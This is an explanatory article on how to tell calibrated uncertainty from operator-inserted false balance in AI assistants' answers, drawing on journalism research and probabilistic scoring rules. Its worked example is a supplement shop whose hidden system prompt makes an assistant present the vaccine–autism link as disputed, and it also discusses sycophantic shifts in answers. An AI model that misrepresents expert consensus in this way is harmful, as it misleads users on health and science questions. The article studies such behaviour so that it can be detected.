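# Telling calibrated uncertainty from false balance inserted by operators in AI assistants' answers

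## What has to be told apart

People ask AI assistants factual questions about medicine, history, science and politics. When specialists disagree about a matter, a good answer makes that clear. But the business that runs an assistant can also instruct it to describe a matter as disputed, and further training can have the same effect.

Two invented assistants give the same answer, "Experts disagree about this," to different questions. A museum runs the first on its website, where a visitor asks why the palace states of the eastern Mediterranean collapsed around 1200 BC. Historians do disagree about this, and still argue over drought, invasion, earthquakes and the breakdown of trade. A shop that sells food supplements runs the second, and a customer asks it whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Experts do not seriously disagree about that, because researchers have looked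 for the link in large populations and have not found it. The shop had instructed its assistant to present both sides of any health question, and the customer cannot see that instruction.

### Who shapes the answer

Each assistant runs on a language model, a program with billions of numerical settings (its weights) that developers adjust by training it on enormous amounts of text. The assistant is this model in the role of a conversation partner. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the rulebook that the maker of ChatGPT publishes for its models, uses "model" and "assistant" almost interchangeably. The October 2026 revision uses "GPT" instead of "the assistant", as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). The distinction between model and assistant is harmless to ignore for most purposes, but it matters here because the museum and the shop could both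 be renting the same model.

The museum and the shop are operators, meaning businesses, agencies or developers that deploy an assistant and set its standing instructions. The user is whoever talks to the assistant. Operator and user are roles, and one person can fill both, as Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues note in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. For example, a developer who builds a chatbot and then tries it out alone is both operator and user.

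Operators mostly instruct the model through the system prompt, text that it receives before the user's first message. The model processes this text together with the question, so a single line in it can affect every answer in the conversation. Users usually cannot see the system prompt. In OpenAI's terms, a "system message" comes from OpenAI itself, while the operator, or "developer", writes "developer messages". This difference matters little to users, since OpenAI acknowledges that they may be unaware of either.

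Fine-tuning, unlike a system prompt, changes the model's weights. It trains the model further, typically on many example conversations, until answers like those in the examples become more likely. If the examples treat well-established findings as controversial, the model can keep doing so even without an instruction. An operator can remove a system prompt and start a new conversation, but undoing fine-tuning requires going back to the earlier weights or training the model again. There is also no ordinary commercial assistant without any fine-tuning to compare against. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned its models on conversations to make them behave as assistants.

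### Doubt in the words, in the evidence and in the model

Stated uncertainty is the degree of doubt that an answer conveys. An assistant may express it as a number ("60% likely"), a hedge such as "probably", or a description of experts as divided. A percentage is about the claim itself, whereas "experts disagree" is about people, so an assistant could have excellent grounds for both a 95% estimate and a remark that a few specialists reject the claim. Experts may also all agree that nobody knows the answer, in which case the question is open but "experts disagree" is false.

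The standard for stated probabilities is calibration, which means how closely they match the share of claims that turn out to be true. If an assistant gives each of a hundred claims a 70% probability, about seventy should be true. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of answers, and a single answer isn't enough to establish it.

A phrase like "experts disagree" gives no percentage to check, so it has to be judged against some other outside standard, or benchmark of evidence. Forecasts can be checked against resolved outcomes. For scientific questions, the usual candidates are a formal expert assessment or a survey of experts. Official positions are easier to use, but they can be wrong or out of date, and Askell and colleagues want Claude's uncertainty to follow evidence and sound reasoning even when that conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. That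 seems right in principle, but it makes checking harder, because someone then has to show that the official body, rather than the model, is wrong about the evidence.

Faithful uncertainty is a separate standard, which requires stated uncertainty to match the model's own confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. A model that assigns 99% probability to a false claim and states it without hedging meets this standard. "Confidence" here need not imply any feeling. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and researchers can compare the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false" after a claim. They can also ask the model the same question fifty times and count how often the same answer comes back. The two measures may disagree, which makes it harder to describe a model's confidence as one number.

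Askell and colleagues use "calibrated" to cover two requirements. A model's uncertainty should rest on evidence, and the model should convey no belief "with more or less confidence than it actually has". These requirements coincide for a well-informed model, but a badly informed one cannot meet both, because the confidence it has differs from the confidence the evidence warrants. Changing the wording of its answers will not fix this, because the model needs better information.

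False balance, a term from the study of journalism, means presenting positions as more evenly matched than the evidence supports. Even true sentences can create it. If ten researchers in ten thousand reject a finding, "some experts disagree" is literally true, but a reader who knows nothing else will think the finding is more disputed than it is. The order of the arguments and the space each gets can give the same false impression. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how models respond to science sceptics, applies the term to answers that treat an established finding and its fringe rejection as comparably credible.

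That study tested for false balance caused by sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to believe or want, rather than by the operator. A user who opens with "I think this is overblown" might get a softer answer on climate change than one who simply asks. The models in the study did not shift towards false balance under such pressure. Sycophancy still has to be considered, because an answer that changes with the user's opinion can look exactly like one that follows a hidden instruction.

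*Claude's Constitution* (Askell et al.) defines the related term "epistemic cowardice" as giving deliberately vague or non-committal answers to avoid controversy or placate people. This only partly overlaps with false balance. A model that assigns equal probability to both sides of the vaccine question produces false balance when it reports those odds, but it isn't being evasive.

The opposite fault is false certainty, presenting an open question as settled. If the museum's assistant said only that drought destroyed the palace states, the visitor would be as badly served as the shop's customer. An operator can cause this too, for instance by telling an assistant never to hedge because hedging sounds unprofessional.

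### Settled, open and value questions

Whether "experts disagree" is a fault depends on the kind of question. A factual question is settled when the evidence is strong enough that specialists no longer take the alternatives seriously. Whether the vaccine causes autism is settled in this sense, though new evidence could in principle reopen any settled question. A factual question is open when it has an answer that people may yet find, but the available evidence leaves more than one answer plausible. The cause of the collapse around 1200 BC is an open question.

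Questions can be more or less settled, and a single topic can include both settled and open ones. It is settled that human emissions warm the climate, but scientists give a range for how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will produce. An assistant that says "the science is uncertain" may be right about the amount of warming but badly misleading about the cause, and a user who asked a loosely worded question may not notice which of the two the answer addressed.

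Questions of value ask what is good, fair or worthwhile. Evidence can inform them but cannot settle them, so presenting several views may be right. Anthropic defends even-handedness on political questions by arguing that a model that unfairly advantages certain views fails to respect the user's independence. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes "maximum equal approval" as a test of even-handedness. On a controversial topic, as many people as possible on each side should agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve.

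This rule has many advantages for value questions. It is less safe for factual ones, because it measures approval, and the public can keep disputing a topic long after researchers have settled it. People who reject a finding might accept that an answer presents their view fairly even if it adds that the evidence is against it. Or they might withhold approval until the answer softens, in which case aiming for equal approval would push the answer towards false balance. How often that would happen is an empirical question.

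The 2025 *Model Spec* sorts questions in a similar way, with separate guidance for facts, personal tastes and morals. On factual questions OpenAI wants the positions with the strongest scientific support to get the emphasis. Where a topic has several perspectives, attention should be in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Those are two yardsticks, and they can disagree: plenty of beliefs have wide public acceptance and little evidence. OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality" where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. Asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the assistant should just say yes. So a value question can be one-sided too, although no survey of outcomes will show it. (OpenAI replaced this text in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found them philosophically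 and practically similar.)

Many public disputes mix facts and values. One of OpenAI's own examples is "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" The recommended answer mentions revenue for public services and fairness on one side, and lower investment, slower growth and rich people moving their money abroad on the other. Much of this is factual. Economists can study how much revenue a particular increase would raise, how much investment it would deter, and how many people would leave. The answers may be well established for one tax in one country and unsettled for another. The rest is a matter of values: how much inequality is acceptable, what the rich owe to everyone else, and how much growth a society should give up for a more equal distribution.

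A balanced answer is appropriate for the value part of the question, but whether it is appropriate for the factual part depends on the evidence. OpenAI's example attributes the claim about investment to "opponents", which makes a measurable effect sound like one camp's opinion. If studies of the tax agreed on the size of the effect, an answer in this two-sided format would hide their agreement, and the user couldn't tell from the wording. Splitting the question into its value and factual parts before judging the answer addresses this problem.

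### Three questions about one answer

For the factual part of any question, we need to check whether the stated uncertainty fits the evidence, whether it fits the model's own confidence, and whether an instruction or training caused it.

In a trivial sense, training causes everything a model does, so the cause of an answer can be identified only by comparing it with a baseline answer, which is what the same model says to the same question without the instruction or training under study. This step is easy to skip. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) tested models under an instruction to answer yes or no, and they nearly always obeyed. The rate of balanced answers ranged from zero to 11% across topics, models and settings, and was mostly zero, with abortion and LGBT rights the clear exceptions. The paper takes these exceptions as a sign that models can be "hard-coded" to avoid a direct answer on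 such topics. Developers may have trained them that way, but the models could also have picked up the habit from ordinary text, in which people argue about abortion at length. The rates alone cannot show which explanation is right.

The three questions can have different answers in the same case, as the table shows with some of the situations that could lead an assistant to give the same reply, "Experts disagree about this."

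| Situation | Fits the evidence? | Fits the model's confidence? | Did an instruction or fine-tuning cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question; the model is unsure and has no relevant instruction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Settled question; the model is confident, but the system prompt demands both sides | No | No | Yes |
| Open question; the model is overconfident, and the system prompt tells it to mention disagreement | Yes | No | Yes |
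| Settled question; the model is wrongly doubtful and has no relevant instruction | No | Yes | No |
| Settled question; fine-tuning has lowered the model's confidence as well as changing its wording | No | Yes | Yes |

An operator's instruction doesn't prove that an answer is faulty. If a model is overconfident about an open question, telling it to mention disagreement improves the answer, even though the wording no longer matches the model's confidence. A model may also give a misleading answer without anyone interfering, because it learned too little about the subject, or learned it from poor sources, and is more doubtful than it should be.

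An answer contains false balance inserted by an operator only if it misrepresents the evidence and the operator's instruction or fine-tuning caused it to. The operator need not have bad intentions. The supplement shop may have written "present both sides" to avoid complaints, without thinking about vaccines. A mismatch between the uncertainty in the answer and the model's confidence is a useful clue, because it suggests that something has kept the answer from reflecting that confidence. This clue is missing in the last row of the table, where fine-tuning has changed the model's confidence too.

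Resolved outcomes, expert assessments and surveys of experts help show whether the uncertainty an answer expresses fits the evidence. Repeated sampling, the model's probabilities and measurements of its internal activity help show whether that uncertainty fits the model's confidence. The most direct evidence of what caused the answer to express uncertainty comes from experiments that add or remove an instruction or compare a model before and after fine-tuning, and from the text of the system prompt where someone has obtained it.

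## How false balance was studied in journalism

Researchers studied false balance in newspapers long before companies sold AI assistants. Their main method is content analysis, in which coders read a large sample of articles and use written rules to sort each one into a category. Some researchers have also run experiments, giving people different versions of a news story and comparing their beliefs afterwards.

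### Counting balanced articles

In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined how the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. They sampled roughly every sixth of the 3,543 news stories they found, for a total of 636. They left out editorials, columns and letters, which aren't expected to be balanced. News reporters, however, follow a norm of giving two sides in a dispute about the same attention. The norm also saves work, because a reporter on deadline can quote both sides without finding out who is right.

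Boykoff and Boykoff judged the stories mainly against reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Of the sampled stories, 340 dealt with whether human activity contributes to warming. Of these, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the human contribution and to the view that natural fluctuations explained all the warming. Another 35% covered both views but emphasised the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. The 53% amounts to 179 stories, or 28% of the full sample, though summaries often shorten the result to "half of articles".

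The benchmark is less reliable for the early years. Boykoff and Boykoff quote the IPCC's finding of a "discernible" human influence from a 1996 report, but the articles they studied start in 1988. A reporter who gave both views equal attention in 1990 may have been closer to the evidence than one who did so in 2002.

Coverage in 1988 and 1989 mostly emphasised the human contribution. It shifted to balance around 1990, which Boykoff and Boykoff attribute to the issue becoming more political and to a small group of sceptics becoming regular sources. Industry groups later tried to get sceptics more coverage. In a draft plan leaked in 1998, opponents of climate action proposed to recruit sympathetic scientists and train them in public relations, with a media budget of $600,000. They planned to measure success partly by content analysis, using the percentage of news articles that raised questions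 about climate science. A reporter who gave these scientists equal space would have helped the plan succeed without taking instructions from its backers.

Boykoff and Boykoff also coded what the stories said about action. Of 367 relevant stories, 78% gave roughly equal attention to options ranging from cautious and voluntary to urgent and mandatory. They counted this as bias too because, in their view, scientists agreed that immediate, mandatory action was needed.

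This second measure drew an objection that seems right. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), a blog post, argued that the study failed to separate science from policy properly. A later post, Inkstain (2008), accepted that reporters had a false-balance problem in describing the science, but complained that the paper confused this with the question of what people ought to do. Whether to make emission cuts mandatory is partly a question of values, which scientists' agreement cannot settle. The objection therefore mostly invalidates the 78% figure, but it does not affect the 53% figure.

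Balanced coverage of the cause of warming then became much rarer. Boykoff's own replication found that the balanced share of American newspaper articles fell from more than a third in 2003 to about 3% in 2006. The longest follow-up was *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (2021), by McAllister, Daly and colleagues, including Boykoff. They sampled 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They excluded articles that took no view on the causes of climate change, which left 2,662.

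| Boykoff and Boykoff: 340 articles, 1988–2002 | Share | McAllister and colleagues: 2,662 articles, 2005–2019 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only the human contribution | 5.9% | Human activity is the only cause | 0.1% |
| Gives both sides, emphasises the human contribution | 35.3% | Human activity contributes significantly, alongside natural variation | 90.0% |
| Gives both sides roughly equal attention | 52.6% | Human activity and natural variation contribute equally | 5.6% |
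| Gives both sides, emphasises doubt | 6.2% | Human activity contributes negligibly | 4.2% |

The rows do not quite match, because the older categories describe how an article handles two sides and the newer ones describe what it conveys about the cause. An article that takes human-caused warming for granted and quotes no sceptic belongs in the first row on the left, but probably in the second on the right. Some of the rise from 35% to 90% therefore comes from the change in categories. The newer study also included editorials and letters.

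The fall in balance is more trustworthy, because coders in both studies looked for roughly equal attention to competing views. Both studies include the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, whose balanced shares in the newer one were 6.9% and 3.9%. Rewording alone is very unlikely to explain a drop that large. McAllister and colleagues noticed that other researchers were still citing the 2004 paper, often as evidence of a current problem, and concluded that it was time to stop making blanket statements about the dominance of balanced climate coverage.

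In two of the three least accurate newspapers, articles that treated the human contribution as negligible had come to outnumber those that balanced the two views. Canada's *National Post*, which had the lowest share of accurate articles (71%), treated the human contribution as negligible in 20% of its articles and balanced the two views in 9%. Britain's *Daily Mail* showed almost the same split. In the third, Australia's *Daily Telegraph*, 8 of 52 articles balanced the two views and 7 treated the human contribution as negligible.

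Accurate articles can still give a lopsided picture if the wrong people get the attention. UC Merced's *Media Creates False Balance on Climate Science, Study Shows* quotes researchers who concluded from disparities in media coverage that false balance persisted. McAllister and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Wetts, who found that press releases opposing climate action received about twice as much coverage as those calling for it. This finding is compatible with the 90% figure because Wetts measured who got attention, while McAllister's team measured what each article conveyed about the cause of climate change.

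The definition of "balanced" matters even more in research on vaccines. In a 2008 study reported in The Dish's *How Vaccine Denial Spread* (2013), Christopher Clarke classed 60% of British and 49% of American newspaper articles from 1998 to 2006 on vaccines and autism as balanced. But he counted articles as balanced if they mentioned both views or neither, so these percentages are not rates of false balance.

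### Why reporters quoted dissenters

Counting articles doesn't show why reporters wrote them that way. They may have been following the norm of balance or using conflict to attract readers, and some may have agreed with the dissenters.

Brüggemann and Engesser (2017), in *Beyond false balance*, tried to separate these explanations by surveying the people who wrote the articles. They analysed 936 articles from 2011 and 2012, published by 25 news outlets in Germany, India, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Coders checked whether each article challenged any of four statements: that the world is warming, that humans are the main cause, that this is dangerous, and that emissions must fall. Only 2–4% of articles challenged any given statement, and fewer than a handful openly debated them.

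Yet almost one in five articles mentioned or quoted a "contrarian", Brüggemann and Engesser's term for a public figure who rejects these statements. Over 69% of those articles portrayed the contrarian negatively, a practice they call "dismissive quotation". In one example, a *Guardian* writer explained that 600 British members of parliament had voted for a climate law before quoting one of the three who had voted against it. The few writers who sided with contrarians tended not to quote them. Left-leaning papers quoted contrarians more often than right-leaning papers, which more often challenged the science. Counting quotations alone would therefore have made the left-leaning papers seem more sceptical.

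In the survey, journalists' own views of the science predicted the slant of their articles, but their views on whether contrarians deserve an equal voice did not predict how often they quoted them. One columnist at the London *Daily Telegraph* wrote 48% of the 77 British articles that challenged the basic science. Brüggemann and Engesser concluded that the norm of balance no longer explains why contrarians appear in the news. Only 62 journalists, 36% of those invited, answered the survey, and they may differ from those who didn't. The finding is also about 2011 and 2012, so we can't use it to explain coverage in the 1990s.

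In a 1995 study that Brüggemann and Engesser later took as their model, Dearing examined American newspaper coverage of three maverick scientific claims, including an alternative theory of the cause of AIDS, and then surveyed the reporters. They knew that the mavericks' science was not credible but wrote about it neutrally, which made it look credible. Their wording therefore matched neither the evidence nor their own confidence in the claims. Dearing attributed this to the news value of conflict and an American fondness for outsiders.

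In *Are Experts (News)Worthy?*, Merkley (2020) found a different problem: reporters seldom passed on what experts thought about the points they agree on, and hardly ever mentioned that they agree. The study used software to analyse more than 280,000 news stories on ten issues where scientists or economists largely agree, and human readers analysed part of the set. The stories came from newspapers, television networks and the Associated Press, dating back to 1980, according to The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters. Coverage mostly favoured the side that experts support and only occasionally cited contrarian experts. When expert agreement did come up, it was usually among politicians' claims and counterclaims, according to Merkley's dissertation *When experts talk, does anyone listen?* (2019). People could therefore read mostly correct arguments for years without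 learning that few specialists dispute them.

### What balanced articles do to readers

The Open University's *MMR and the media* discusses a British study of coverage of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Journalists covered both sides of the controversy, which left the misleading impression that the evidence for each side was equally strong. But a survey cannot show that the coverage caused this belief, since people also hear about vaccines from friends and doctors.

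In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, only claims against it, only claims for it, or an unrelated article. People who read the balanced version were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, and more likely to believe that experts were divided. Northwestern University (2022) reported that its researchers Imundo and Rapp found a similar effect for climate change, where coverage that presents both sides can lead people to doubt the scientific consensus.

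Koehler's *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016) lists two older experiments with less clear results. Corbett and Durfee found in 2004 that adding a disagreeing expert's comments had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed, but mentioning other studies with opposite results did. In 2012, Jensen and Hurley gave people pairs of conflicting articles, which raised perceived uncertainty on one topic and lowered it on another.

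Participants in all these experiments had little information besides the article. A reader who sees one expert on each side and knows nothing else has fairly good reason to guess that experts are split. Koehler therefore gave every participant the true number of experts on each side.

In the first set of experiments, people saw a table showing how many critics had given an unnamed film positive, mixed or negative reviews, and estimated its average score out of 100. Half of the ten films had mostly good reviews, while critics had been lukewarm or divided about the others. Some participants also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews, clearly labelled as such. These excerpts should not have changed the estimates much, because the table already included both reviews. But participants who read them estimated a smaller gap between the two groups of films than those who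 saw only the table.

The effect was modest, at 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations (the typical spread between participants) in three versions of the experiment. In the first version, the average estimate for a good film fell from 90.0 to 88.4. The effect was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt, which made sure they read it.

Koehler also asked participants in that last version how much the critics had agreed overall, and the opposing excerpts lowered the ratings by more than a standard deviation. Part of that drop may come from the wording, because one of the questions was whether "the reviews of a movie" often disagreed, and people who had just read ten pairs of contradictory reviews may have answered about those.

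The economics experiment is closer to the cases that worry critics of the media. Koehler used real answers from a panel of leading American economists. 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards for cars, and 2% disagreed. On whether a higher federal minimum wage would clearly hurt the job prospects of low-skilled workers, 38% agreed and 36% disagreed. Each of the 393 participants in the analysis saw the percentages for one of four such statements. Some also read a comment from an economist on each side.

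Participants who had read the comments perceived less agreement on statements where economists mostly agreed, even with the percentages on the same screen, but the comments made little difference on statements where economists were divided. This difference between the two kinds of statement accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained. Participants who had read the comments were also less inclined to think that economists agreed enough to guide government policy. However, the distortion was not statistically significant when Koehler asked how many of 20 further economists would agree. Perhaps people used the percentages when they had to produce a number, and otherwise went by their impression of the comments.

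One comment also shows that dividing opinions into two sides can be crude. 86% of the panel agreed that charging more for taxis at busy times benefits consumers. The comment from the opposing side included the sentence "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose."

Koehler suggests several explanations. People may fail to discount a comment even when they know someone picked it because it was unusual. Two opposing comments may also lead people to think of the experts as two camps, which pulls their estimates towards an even split. The experiments did not test these explanations against each other. They also used unnamed films and fairly technical economic questions, and Koehler leaves open how people with strong opinions would react.

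### Reporting the weight of evidence

The usual remedy is "weight-of-evidence" reporting, which the communication researcher Sharon Dunwoody set out in 2005. The reporter finds out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and includes this in the story. The reporter can still include the minority view, and must describe it accurately, but also tells readers that it is a minority view.

A 2011 review for the BBC Trust, then the BBC's governing body, suggested that some of the broadcaster's science coverage had shown false balance. The BBC then began offering its reporters workshops on the problem. In its 2014 conclusions, which Koehler quotes, the Trust stressed that journalists should try to establish where scientific agreement lies and make that clear to audiences.

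Dunwoody and a colleague later distinguished two versions of the idea: a "weight-of-experts" statement, which describes only how expert opinion divides, and a weight-of-evidence account, which also explains the evidence behind it. They gave 759 people different versions of an invented news story about pharmaceutical pollution. According to The Journalist's Resource, people who read the weight-of-experts version became more certain about what scientists believed, which in turn made them more certain about what they themselves believed. In a 2015 paper described in the same article, Myers and co-authors found that giving a number did more to correct people's mistakes about the climate consensus than saying "most" or "the majority".

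These statements reduce the effect of false balance but don't always remove it. Koehler's participants had exact percentages, but the opposing comments still influenced them. Vividness may be part of the reason. In another 2015 experiment, which Koehler cites, Dixon and colleagues found that numbers did more to offset false balance about vaccines when shown with a photograph of scientists from the majority.

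Some reporters have gone further than Dunwoody proposed. Sara Shipley Hiles and a co-author interviewed experienced environmental journalists, who regretted having covered climate change as a controversy and now favoured giving sceptics little or no space. Koehler's results give them some support if the only aim is an accurate impression of what experts think, since readers cannot give too much weight to an opposing comment they never see. The drawback is that those readers do not learn the minority's argument.

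### When the consensus is wrong or the label is

A consensus can be mistaken. Doctors long believed that stress and lifestyle were the main causes of peptic ulcers, until two Australian researchers showed that a bacterium causes them. The researchers received a Nobel Prize in 2005. A weight-of-evidence story written just before their discovery would have misled readers about what causes ulcers.

Weight-of-evidence reporting would still have given an accurate account of what specialists thought at the time, which is all it offers. Reporters could have described the bacterial theory as a minority view with some new evidence behind it, and revised that description as the evidence grew. Giving every dissenter equal space would not have avoided the mistake, because most dissenters turn out to be wrong and nobody knew in advance that these two would be right.

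Pielke, a writer on science policy, makes the more practical argument that the "balance as bias" thesis succeeded too well, pushing certain voices out of the established media and leaving climate reporting with almost no differences of opinion. The usual answer, given in an article on the science site PsyPost, is that a right to be heard is not a right to be taken seriously. That answer works against someone who denies that the world is warming, but not against a qualified researcher who accepts the warming and disputes, say, how much it affects a particular kind of storm.

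Brüggemann and Engesser partly support Pielke here, although they consider contrarians overrepresented. They think journalists overlooked the more relevant debates about climate change because they focused on "warners" and "deniers". A newsroom that responds to false balance by cutting all disagreement creates false certainty instead. A reporter can avoid both by weighing each claim separately.

Deciding what counts as balanced is also a problem. McAllister's team had two people code each article independently and reached a respectable agreement score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But the coders often had to discuss tone, because some writers mocked climate science without denying anything. Brüggemann and Engesser's coders failed their first reliability test and passed only after the researchers simplified the rules and trained them for three more weeks.

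Two trained coders could agree on a label every time and a reader could still reasonably object to it. One of McAllister's examples of a balanced article is a 2014 *Times* report on a sceptical scientist's evidence to a British parliamentary committee. The report quotes the scientist and then the chairman, who disagreed. As worded, the category is for articles suggesting that human activity and natural variation contribute equally, but nothing in the quoted passage suggests that.

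### From newspapers to assistants

Researchers who check chatbots for false balance can reuse much of this work, starting with the coding categories. An answer can give only the established view, give both the established and fringe views but favour the established one, treat the two as equals, or favour the fringe. Coders should also record whether an answer rebuts a dissenting view or merely repeats it, because counting phrases such as "some experts" would miss this difference.

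The gap Merkley found between giving facts and conveying proportion matters at least as much for assistants. Suppose the supplement shop's assistant writes one accurate paragraph about the large studies of vaccines and autism, and another about parents who remain worried. A fact-checker might find no error in either, but the customer could still think the question is open, because the assistant never mentioned how few researchers think so. Koehler's results suggest that adding a percentage would help, though perhaps not enough if the two paragraphs are equally long. However, Koehler tested short written comments, whereas a customer can ask an assistant how many experts hold each view.

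Sampling is harder with AI assistants than with newspapers. A newspaper prints the same article for all its readers and keeps it in an archive, so McAllister's team could draw at random from 246,320 articles. An assistant writes a new answer for each user, usually with no public record. An auditor therefore has to make up questions and collect the answers, and the resulting percentage describes those answers rather than the ones users receive. The auditor also has to ask each question more than once, since the same assistant may give a balanced answer on one attempt and a firm one on the next.

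Brüggemann and Engesser could match articles to named journalists and ask them what they believed. The supplement shop's customer also has no named editor to ask. But a researcher with access to the model and the system prompt can obtain a baseline answer, which was never possible with a newspaper reporter.

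## How stated uncertainty is scored

Auditors can ask an assistant for the percentage chance that each of a thousand claims is true. When they later learn which claims were true, they can use a short formula to turn the percentages and outcomes into one score. Most such formulas come from weather forecasting, where people have long had to compare a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain with one who gives 90%.

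### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced the best-known score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In its usual modern form, the Brier score is the average of (q − y)² over all the claims, where q is the stated probability that a claim is true, and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. For a claim stated with 90% probability, (q − y)² is 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. An assistant that always states 50% scores 0.25, whichever claims are true.

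Suppose a forecaster believes that a claim has probability p but considers stating some other number q. On that belief, the penalty will be (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. The expected penalty is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The forecaster cannot control p(1 − p), the part of the expected score that comes from not knowing the answer. The other term, (p − q)², is zero only when q equals p, so stating anything except the real belief makes the expected score worse. A score with this property is strictly proper. If some other answer can match the honest answer's expected score but never beat it, the score is proper but not strictly proper.

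Some reasonable-looking penalties fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between q and y, a forecaster who believed the probability was 70% would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70% and only 0.30 by saying 100%. According to Waghmare and Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of propriety in 1956.

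Accuracy, the measure that most AI benchmarks report, is proper but not strictly proper. It depends only on which side of 50% an answer falls, so 51% and 99% earn the same score. An instruction that lowered an assistant's confidence from 95% to 55% on every settled question would leave its accuracy unchanged. Published results might not reveal the change either. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reports covered dozens of benchmarks, but none gave a calibration result.

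The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which I. J. Good proposed in 1952. If an assistant gives a claim probability q, the penalty is −ln(q) if the claim is true and −ln(1 − q) if it is false. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, but it penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence of the same size. Suppose a claim has an 80% chance of being true, and one assistant says 95% while another says 65%. Both are 15 points off and have an expected Brier score of 0.1825. Their expected logarithmic scores are 0.640 for the overconfident assistant and 0.555 for the underconfident one, against 0.500 for an assistant that says 80%. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) describes this as a reward for erring on the side of caution. Anyone who wants to penalize false balance and false certainty equally therefore has a reason to prefer the Brier score.

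The logarithmic penalty is infinite when something happens that a forecaster gave a probability of zero. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared a Korean solar-flare forecast with three others, and one such miss made the Korean forecast's average penalty infinite. Language models often give answers with a stated confidence of 100%. In the tests in *Rescaling confidence* (2026), most stated confidences fell on two or three values, such as 95 and 100. A single wrong answer given with 100% confidence makes an assistant's average logarithmic penalty infinite, however good its other answers are.

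### Splitting the Brier score

An assistant that knows a lot but states the wrong percentages can have the same Brier score as one that states sensible percentages but knows little. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to measure these two faults separately in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973).

To use Murphy's split, group the claims by stated probability. Group k has n_k of the N claims, all with the stated probability q_k, and a share o_k of them is true. The share of true claims in the whole set is ō. Then

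Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

- reliability = Σ (n_k/N)(q_k − o_k)²
- resolution = Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Reliability measures miscalibration, the gap between the probabilities the assistant states and how often it is right, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how well the stated probabilities separate true claims from false ones, so a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the share of claims that are true, and it is largest, at 0.25, when half of them are.

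Dimitriadis and colleagues used a version of this split on the solar-flare forecasts, for which the uncertainty was 0.211. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's forecast had a reliability term of 0.006 and a resolution of 0.073, for a Brier score of 0.144. The Korean forecast was nearly as well calibrated, with a reliability term of 0.007, but its resolution was only 0.035. A forecast from Trinity College Dublin had better resolution than the Korean one, at 0.052, but its reliability term was about five times as large, at 0.034.

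The Dublin forecast would be easier to improve. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can always repair a forecast's reliability after the fact but cannot improve its resolution. If the events that a forecaster rates at 60% happen 80% of the time, anyone with the records can read "60%" as "80%". Relabelling doesn't help when the forecaster gives the same number to flare days and quiet days.

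### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability along the bottom and the share of claims that proved true up the side. A perfectly calibrated assistant has all its points on the diagonal. If the claims it rates at 70% are true 90% of the time, their point lies above the diagonal.

A point above the diagonal means underconfidence when the percentage is a model's confidence in its own answer, as it is in many studies. When the percentage is the probability that a given claim is true, underconfidence can also put a point below the diagonal, as when an assistant gives 30% to claims that are almost all false. Pulling every probability towards 50% puts points above the diagonal on the right of the diagram and below it on the left, while exaggerating probabilities towards 0% or 100% does the reverse.

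Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. The auditor sorts the claims into bins, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of true claims. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of claims in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_k/N)|o_k − q_k|.

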